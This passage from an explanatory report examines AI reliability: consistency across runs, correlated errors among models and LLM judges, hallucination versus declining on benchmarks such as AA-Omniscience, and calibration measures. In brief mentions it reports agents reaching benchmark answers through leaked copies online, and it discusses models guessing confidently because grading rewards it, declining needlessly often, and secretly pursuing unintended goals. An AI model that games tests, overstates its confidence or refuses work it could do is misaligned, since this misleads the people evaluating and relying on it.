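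The four most accurate agents had the four highest scores for outcome consistency (0.81 to 0.87). The least accurate agent came fifth, with 0.80, probably because an agent that nearly always fails is consistent too. An agent that completed about half of the tasks had the lowest score, 0.55. Greater capability may therefore make outcomes less consistent at first and more consistent once an agent succeeds at most tasks. The most accurate agent had a discrimination score of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, so its confidence hardly helped to identify its failures.

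An earlier draft of the study reported lower consistency because its formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results. An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five got 0 instead of 0.36. Princeton also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers, for example on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark, and blocked these routes for the final version. A smaller distortion remains in the final version, where using only five runs makes an agent look somewhat more consistent than it is. The erratic model, whose true score is 0.36, would average about 0.49.

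### If accuracy gets high enough

An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so one could argue that reliability will improve on its own as accuracy rises. The formula for outcome consistency supports this to some extent. The average of the squares of a set of numbers is never smaller than the square of the numbers' average, so an agent with an overall success rate of a has a consistency of at least (2a − 1)². That minimum rises from 0.36 at 80% accuracy to 0.96 at 99%.

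Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds as accuracy approaches 100%, but consider it of no practical use, since current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and developers keep building harder ones. An agent with 80% accuracy could resemble either the stable model or the erratic one, and developers can make targeted repairs only for the stable model's failures. They think accuracy alone would be enough to judge an agent for high-stakes work only at the 99.9% to 99.999% mentioned in the previous section.

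Rabanser and colleagues also concede that progress in reliability can be slower than progress in accuracy without being slow in absolute terms. In their essay on an earlier version of the study, they note that a straight line through the reliability scores would reach 100% in three years, though they doubt that progress will be linear.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, and the language model that checked for broken rules can make mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Consistency is also not always desirable, since a brainstorming assistant that produced the same ideas every time would score well but be of little use.

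### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether more capable models fail in the same way each time or in a different way on each run. They used a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely individual runs scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions, divided by the total error. It is 0 if a model repeats every mistake exactly and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

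When runs either pass or fail, the ratio is the chance that another run would succeed after a failed one. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and p is the chance of success on a question, then the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), which add up to the error rate, 1 − p. The stable model's errors are all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The erratic model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 80%.

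For multiple-choice questions, the group mainly used a version based on probabilities. Let f be the probabilities that a model gives the options in one run, f̄ their average over many runs (computed from their logarithms), and y the distribution with all its probability on the right option. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The error splits into D(y‖f̄), which acts as squared bias, and the average of D(f̄‖f), which acts as variance. Two other ways of splitting the error gave similar results.

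The group tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models, which anyone can download. The tasks included questions from GPQA and the general-knowledge test MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being switched off. The group usually sampled at least 30 answers per question. It also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function.

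In all these settings, error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions also tend to take longer reasoning, so the group also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were considerably more incoherent. Instructing models to reason for longer had a much smaller effect, and it lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

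The results for model size were mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, which range up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on MMLU. Their remaining errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In the optimizer experiment, greater size reduced bias faster than variance, which means that larger models learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

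Averaging several attempts worked much as the five-run vote does for the erratic model. When the group combined o4-mini's answers on GPQA, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts and bias did not change. An agent usually can't use this method once it has sent a payment or deleted a file, because it can't undo the first attempt.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for goals that developers train into a system by mistake. They expect a model's other errors to shrink as it becomes more capable, which would leave the mistaken goal as the main source of error.

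### What the ratio leaves out

Critics of the paper objected that the ratio doesn't measure the size of the error. If the erratic model's success rate rose from 80% to 99.9% on every question, its errors would fall by a factor of 200, but its error-incoherence would rise from 80% to 99.9%. A system that almost never failed could therefore count as highly incoherent, and a broken program that gave the same wrong answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

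The ratio is also a poor measure of goals. A model that always gets a chemistry question wrong may lack the knowledge, so bias is not evidence that it is pursuing a goal. Variance doesn't rule out a goal either, because a system could pursue the same unwanted end by different means each time, and in many games the best strategy is to choose moves at random.

The reply to these objections is that developers already work hard to reduce total error, so the useful question is what the remaining failures will look like. A system that secretly pursued its own goal would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, which would count as bias. Failures that differ each time are less likely to add up to sustained harm. In the version of their blog post that followed the criticism, Hägele and colleagues stress that the ratio describes the type of error, not the error rate.

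That reply justifies asking the question, but the experiments provide little evidence about hidden goals. All the models were available by summer 2025, and most of the tasks have a known right answer, so the biased errors probably reflect missing knowledge or skill far more often than a wrong goal. The group acknowledges that its method needs a well-defined target, which limits what it can measure about open-ended or hidden goals.

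The link with reasoning length is the group's most robust finding, but its cause is unclear. The difficulty of the question cannot be the whole explanation, because the link also appears among attempts at the same question. But a long chain of reasoning may support several plausible answers to a question where a short one supports only one or two. The variation in answers would then come from the questions and would appear with any model. Long reasoning could also be a sign that a run had already gone wrong, in which case it would accompany inconsistent errors without causing them.

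The revised post also calls the relationship between a model's intelligence and the incoherence of its errors "inconsistent", which fits the data better than a general claim that smarter models are less coherent. The Qwen3 results support the narrower conclusion that making a model larger reduces its errors but does not reliably make the remaining ones more predictable.

### When different models make the same mistake

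Asking a different model can expose errors that one model keeps repeating, if the two models fail independently. Two stable models that each failed 20 of 100 questions would then share only about four failures, so a wrong answer from one would usually conflict with a right answer from the other.

Actual models make the same errors much more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On a leaderboard with four-option questions, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture were more likely to share errors. So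 were more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable. Test writers include tempting wrong options, which attract people too, so we should expect more overlap than random choice would produce. Faulty answer keys add to the overlap, especially among accurate models, because two models that both give the right answer will both be marked wrong if the key is wrong. An older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions in a benchmark of more than 12,000 that all 37 models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one of these questions, and 36 did so on six more.

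Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that recent models often make the same errors. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better response in each of 400 pairs with a known preference. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no association and 1 means that the models always err together. For ten weaker judges, which they built from five open-weight models, the correlation on the same pairs was 0.18.

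A correlation of 0.56 between two judges' errors greatly weakens the evidence that their agreement provides. Suppose each judge errs 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of the pairs, and a verdict they agreed on would be wrong 0.75% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of the pairs, and a verdict they agree on is wrong about 5.1% of the time, compared with 8% for one judge alone.

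Adding more models brings little further benefit. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of right votes among N models as

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where p is each model's accuracy and ρ is the average correlation. N such models therefore carry as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, the formula that Hossain and colleagues use. Their three leading judges are worth about 1.4 independent judges. No number of judges with the same correlation could be worth more than 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

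This effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be, but a vote has a limit of its own. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives it for questions with two possible answers. If each model has accuracy α and a hidden score behind each model's answer has correlation ρ with the others, the error rate of an ever larger vote approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about 11.7%. Five independent runs of the erratic model already do better than that.

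Tests of actual panels give similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models, each only 80% accurate, would be right 99.6% of the time.

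*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares asking one small model repeatedly with asking different ones, using rough estimates of unknown quantities. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between two answers from different models. By the formula above, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and 30 from different models to about 1.65, so switching models helped only slightly more than asking the same model again.

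Agreement between models is better evidence of correctness in some fields than in others. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, but it was on 6 of 198 GPQA problems. At least 3% of the panel's unanimous GPQA answers were therefore wrong, and the share is higher if the panel was often divided. Four of the six cases were genuine errors in which the models shared a convention or an assumption. In one, all four models gave an energy per mole when the answer key had it per gram.

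Including weaker models can make a panel's errors more independent. In the judging experiment, the correlation between the errors of leading models and those of open-weight models was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strongest judges alone reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, where the leading judges were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best. Hossain and colleagues therefore advise users to test a panel on a small set of examples with trusted answers before relying on its votes, since this can reveal the mistakes its members share.

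## Wrong answers and admitted ignorance

Repeated runs and second opinions can't expose a mistake that every run and every model makes. A model can avoid even such a mistake by declining to answer, for example by saying that it doesn't know. A model can therefore get a question right, get it wrong or decline to answer it. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right, so a declined question lowers it as much as a wrong answer does.

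Two small OpenAI models show how much this can hide. Kalai and colleagues compared their results on SimpleQA, the benchmark of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, answers two percentage points more of the questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it also gives almost three times as many wrong answers. When o4-mini answers a question, it is right 24% of the time, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The newer model probably lost few right answers by declining, since o4-mini attempted nearly every question and got only slightly more right.

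### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, built a test that scores the three outcomes separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An agent based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that only an expert would be likely to answer. Models have to answer from memory, without web search or other tools, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

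Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the answers into four grades. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong. A reply that the model is not certain without checking a table counts as declining. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of right, partly right, wrong and declined questions, then

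net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores 0. The hallucination rate has an unusual denominator, because it leaves out every question that the model got right. To find the share of all questions that a model gets wrong, one has to multiply:

error rate = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

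At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, with 39% right, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus got slightly fewer right (36%) but came first with a net score of 4.8, because it also got fewer wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got only 16% right and had a hallucination rate of 26%. By the formula above, GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions and Haiku on about 22%. Larger models with downloadable weights were more accurate than smaller ones but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

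In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a revised version of the test without the questions that had become too easy. Removing them lowers most models' scores, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The table shows results for two leading models on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as of November 1, 2026. Values marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones, and one row does not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

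| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | ≈ 22% | ≈ 10% | ≈ 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | ≈ 59% | ≈ 5% | ≈ 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of all the models, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, which is accuracy minus error rate. Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so its error rate was 22%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 69% of the questions it did not get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that share was 11% and the net score was 54, so its unknown accuracy x satisfies x − 0.11(1 − x) = 0.54, which gives x = 0.65/1.11, or about 59%.

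Fable 5.1's hallucination rate of 69% applies only to the third of the questions that the model did not get right, so it was wrong on 22% of all questions. A hypothetical, less knowledgeable model that got 34% right and had a hallucination rate of 40% would seem more trustworthy by that measure, but it would be wrong on 26% of all questions. As a model learns more, its hallucination rate can rise while its errors fall.

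The rate also covers a different set of questions for each model. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can easily decline, while a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough. A capable model has partial knowledge of more subjects, so it may face harder decisions about when to decline.

### When models stopped declining

The first chatbots declined to answer less often than the models before them. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from the open BLOOM project. Some were base models, and developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, often with human feedback. Nine pairs of models differed only in this further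 training, so the researchers could separate its effect from the effect of size.

The questions covered addition with up to 100 digits, anagrams, geography, science and practical changes to texts, such as rearranging a timetable. The group worded each question in 15 ways. It also scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the share of people that survey participants expected to get it wrong.

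Larger and more heavily tuned models got more questions right. They also declined to answer far less often, and wrong answers replaced much of what had been declined. GPT-4 hardly ever declined. Zhou and colleagues found that wrong answers, as a share of all questions not answered correctly, rose markedly with model size. This measure is almost the same as Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate. Models made more errors on harder questions but in most cases did not decline them more often.

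However, Zhou and colleagues counted any output that failed to answer the question as avoidance, including irrelevant text, which base models often produced. The results therefore exaggerate how often the early models admitted ignorance. Tuned models replaced some of the irrelevant text with explicit statements that they did not know, but too few to make up for the overall drop in avoidance. Irrelevant text is still safer for a user than a plausible wrong answer, because anyone can see that it is useless.

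The study found no range of easy questions on which a user could rely on a model completely. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail to add 3,913 and 92. Only GPT-4 on science questions came close to complete reliability, with nearly perfect results up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the easiest level of any subject, with science scores adjusted for lucky guesses. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

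Human checking did not make up for these errors. In a second survey, participants judged whether models' outputs were right and often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognized as hard. They were reliable only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking takes little effort. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might have done better in their own fields.

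None of the 32 models used tools or reasoned at length as later systems do. Zhou and colleagues later collected examples of the same problems in four newer models, including o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. That model unscrambled "electroluminescence" but answered "mummy" for "myyum", which should be "yummy". On some very hard problems, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini worked for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The group chose these examples by hand, so they show that the problems persisted but not how common they were.

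Some later models decline to answer much more often. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of SimpleQA questions, and one model in the launch version of AA-Omniscience declined 58%. AA-Omniscience's instructions encourage declining, so its rates are not directly comparable with those of the older models. But together these results suggest that models came to admit ignorance less often because of how developers trained them in those years, and that greater capability did not make this unavoidable. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the cause was developers' pursuit of high benchmark scores and helpful-looking answers.

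### False statements from true training data

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues explain wrong answers in two steps. They first show that pretraining will produce a base model that generates errors even if its training text contains none.

The argument compares writing statements with classifying them. Let V be the set of plausible statements that are valid and E the set of plausible statements that are errors. In the classification task, half of the examples come from the training distribution, which contains only valid statements, and half are errors picked at random. The task is to say which are valid. Any language model can act as a classifier here. One calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

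err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_class is the share of examples it misclassifies. The last term, δ, is the absolute difference between the total probability of the statements above the cut-off under the model and their total probability under the training distribution.

Both kinds of misclassification lead to errors in generation. If the model puts a false statement above the cut-off, it gives that statement a probability of more than 1/|E| and will sometimes generate it. The model can also put true statements below the cut-off. When δ is small, it gives everything below the cut-off about as much total probability as the training distribution does. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this probability, because each has at most 1/|E|, so errors account for the rest. The factor of 2 is there because each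 kind of example is only half of the classification task.

A question about someone's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If a model misclassifies 10% of such answers and δ is negligible, it will generate a wrong one at least 19% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the cut-off, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training would tend to make that change. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, a subject of the next section.

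### Facts that appear only once

The bound does not specify how often a model will misclassify. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues use an estimate from Alan Turing. In a random sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model cannot work those out.

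Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, N the number of training examples, and |E| the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound is informative only with a lot of data, because the term with N is about 12 percentage points for a million examples but about half a point for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can nearly reach the bound, so the argument does not greatly understate the unavoidable errors in this idealized setting.

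Some kinds of error become less common as models become more capable. Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, because the training text repeats it many times. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. Other mistakes happen because a model is poorly suited to the task, and a better model can avoid them. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. But a model can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning, so it has to have read it or be able to look it up.

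Kalai and colleagues' argument allows for finished chatbots that don't hallucinate. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and declined everything else would never make an error. The bound permits this because the program's δ would be large. Post-training can also teach a model to decline questions, and the second step of the argument addresses why post-training often doesn't.

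### The value of a guess

Benchmarks usually give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score even when the guess is very unlikely to be right, as when the model picks a date at random. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. Developers choose models and training methods partly by their scores on such tests, which favors models that guess.

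A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing earns on average

p − L(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L). To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, one sets L/(1 + L) equal to t and solves for L:

L = t/(1 − t).

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, which does not fit its own formula.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points. At exactly 75%, answering and declining have the same average score. The net score in AA-Omniscience has a penalty of 1, so it rewards answers that are more than 50% likely to be right.

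Which model is better can depend on the penalty for wrong answers. The table shows the November results for Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon under four penalties. Fable 5.1's score without a penalty and both models' scores with a penalty of 1 are published. The other values are calculated from published figures, and rounding in those figures could shift the last row by several points.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence threshold | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
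|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 18 |

Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one, and Carbon is better otherwise. At a threshold of 90%, a model that declined every question would score far higher than Fable 5.1. But Artificial Analysis did not tell the models about any of these penalties, and they might have declined more often if it had.

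### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues do not think that new tests of hallucination will be enough, since developers pay more attention to the established benchmarks. They propose changing those benchmarks so that each question states the penalty for a wrong answer and a model does not have to guess how cautious it should be. The model could then decide whether to risk a guess based on the penalty, as students do in an exam with negative marking.

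Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed successor to the paper. They ran four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which a model answers a question twice and declines if its two answers disagree.

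When the questions did not mention scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The group then added a scoring rule to each question. Declining to answer earned partial credit of t, which leads to the same best strategy as the penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. With the rule stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every threshold, including zero. At zero, the models were told always to answer, so they used the second attempt to pick the better of two answers.

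The models declined more often when the threshold was higher, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored worse at thresholds of 75% and 90% than a model that always declines. At 75%, this means fewer than three quarters of the answers they gave were right. The safeguard can't catch a mistake that a model makes both times, a limit it shares with the votes in the previous section.

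### Doubts about the explanation

The pretraining argument depends on a simplified notion of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier theory of Kalai and Vempala (2024), a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 version avoids this by allowing any division of statements into valid ones and errors, but it still assumes that the training text is free of errors. Kalai and colleagues answer that mistakes in the training text would only raise error rates.

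A second doubt is that a model with web search doesn't need to have memorized a birthday, so the bound for facts seen only once matters less. Kalai and colleagues reply that grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing, and that search does not help with mistakes such as miscounted letters. The HalluHard results give some support to both the doubt and the reply, since web search greatly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's failures on research questions but not in programming.

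The evidence for the second step is weaker than the evidence for the first, which is a mathematical proof. Right-or-wrong grading clearly rewards guessing, but it is less clear how much of the guessing in current models results from it. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini learned to decline half of the SimpleQA questions when nearly all the major benchmarks gave no credit for declining, so developers can reduce guessing without waiting for new scoring rules. The 2026 experiment shows that a stated rule can make a safeguard score better. It did not test whether developers would adopt the safeguard for that reason, or whether training on questions with such a rule would reduce errors in ordinary use.

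Kalai and colleagues also concede that right, wrong and declined are crude categories. A date that is off by one day and an invented court case both count as one error. A long answer can contain several errors, and a model can signal doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question. A single penalty can't reflect how much harm each error would do to a particular user. Kalai and colleagues propose stated thresholds because graders can apply them objectively, even if the exact numbers are somewhat arbitrary.

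### Declining too often

A model that declines every question makes no errors but is useless. On the launch version of AA-Omniscience, it would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest cutting the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point. A model that answered everything and got 50% right would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that always declined would still score 0. No model came close to declining everything; the one that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

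Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' page of November 1, 2026, at 4%, but its net score was not among the three highest. Its net score was therefore at most 46, so it got at most about 48% of the questions right. Per 100 questions, it gave at most about three fewer wrong answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and at least about ten fewer right ones.

This could mean that Argon declines too often or that it can answer fewer questions correctly than Carbon. To find out, a tester could ask the same questions again and tell Argon to guess. If it got most of the declined questions right, it had been declining too often, but if it got few right, declining was sensible.

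The more harmful a wrong answer is, the more likely a model needs to be right before it should guess. Suppose a model declines 1,000 questions and would have answered 700 of them correctly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, answering would have gained 700 points and lost 300, so the model should have answered. If a wrong answer loses three points, answering would have gained 700 and lost 900, so the model was right to decline. The same behavior can therefore be too cautious for a pub quiz but appropriate for questions about drug doses.

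The harm from declining to answer also depends on whether the answer can be found another way. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit systems with search tools, because a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer. A hospital pharmacist who gets no answer can open a handbook. A rural doctor with nobody to call may benefit from an answer that is 70% likely to be right, but only if the doctor knows how likely it is to be right.

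## How calibration and overconfidence are measured

A doctor who sees "70% confident" beside a drug dose needs to know whether that number is informative. Even when a model is well calibrated, its confidence may be no help in identifying its wrong answers, so researchers use several measures.

Two hypothetical models answer the same ten questions, and each gets seven right. Model A gives a confidence of 0.7 for every answer. Model B gives 0.9 for its seven right answers and 0.6 for its three wrong ones.

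### Perfect calibration and the reliability diagram

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Here Ŷ is the model's answer, Y is the right answer and P̂ is the model's confidence. A share p of the answers with confidence p must be right. Model A meets this condition on its ten answers. Model B does not, because all its answers at 0.9 are right and all its answers at 0.6 are wrong.

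No finite test can check the condition exactly, since confidence can take any value and most values will come up rarely or never, so researchers sort the answers into bins, such as those with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7. A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. Model A has a single point, on the diagonal, while Model B has one point slightly above it and one far below. The diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only one answer.

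### Expected calibration error and overconfidence

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. If bin b holds n_b of the N answers, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in b − average confidence in b|.

Model A has an ECE of 0. Model B is off by 0.1 on seven answers and by 0.6 on three, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. Guo and colleagues also describe a measure for high-risk uses, the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin (0.6 for model B).

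The ECE does not distinguish confidence that is too high from confidence that is too low. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, therefore report overconfidence separately:

overconfidence = average confidence − share of right answers.

Model B has an average confidence of 0.81, so its overconfidence is 0.11. This is less than its ECE because its underconfidence when it is right cancels part of its overconfidence when it is wrong. If all its confidences were 0.1 lower, its overconfidence would fall to 0.01 but its ECE would rise to 0.29. A model can therefore have almost no average overconfidence and still be badly calibrated.

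### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (confidence − outcome)².

Lower scores are better. Model A scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and model B scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.115. Model B has the better score, although its ECE is much worse.

The reason becomes clear when the score is split into its parts. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the split as

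Brier = calibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Suppose n_k answers have confidence f_k, a share c_k of those answers is right, and the share of right answers overall is c. Then

calibration = (1/N) Σ n_k (f_k − c_k)²

resolution = (1/N) Σ n_k (c_k − c)²

uncertainty = c(1 − c).

The calibration term measures error, so 0 is best. Resolution measures how much the share of right answers differs between confidence levels, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right, and is 0.21 for both models. Model A's calibration term and resolution are both 0, so its score is 0.21. Model B has a calibration term of 0.115 but a resolution of 0.21, the highest possible with seven right answers out of ten.

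Brier scores from tests of different difficulty are hard to compare because of the uncertainty term. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline of 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and always giving 25% confidence. But a model that got half of the questions right and always gave 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is worse, even though it was perfectly calibrated and answered more questions correctly. This is because the correctness of an answer is easier to predict when answers are wrong three times in four than when they are wrong half the time. A score above 0.1875 therefore does not prove that a model is badly calibrated.

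The same model can also score badly on one measure and well on the other. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese (0.42) but nearly its best Brier score outside English (0.196). A model that was right 2% of the time and always gave 44% confidence would get about the same two scores. It would be hugely overconfident, but its Brier score would still be low because squaring reduces an error of 0.44 to 0.19.

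### Why honest reporting should give the best score

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, and as strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer is 70% likely to be right and reports a confidence of p. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is

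0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21,

which is lowest when p is exactly 0.7. If the penalty were the plain difference between confidence and outcome, without the square, the expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p. Reporting 0.7 would then cost 0.42 and reporting 1 would cost only 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

The logarithmic score, −log of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper. It penalizes confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier score does, since a wrong answer given with 100% confidence receives an infinite penalty.

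The ECE is not a proper scoring rule. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, a model can reach an ECE of 0 by always giving its overall success rate, as model A does. A model with better information about particular answers can't improve on that score by using it.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, they choose a confidence threshold and count the share of right answers above it (hits) and the share of wrong answers above it (false alarms), then repeat this for every threshold. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

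AUROC = P(right > wrong) + ½ P(right = wrong).

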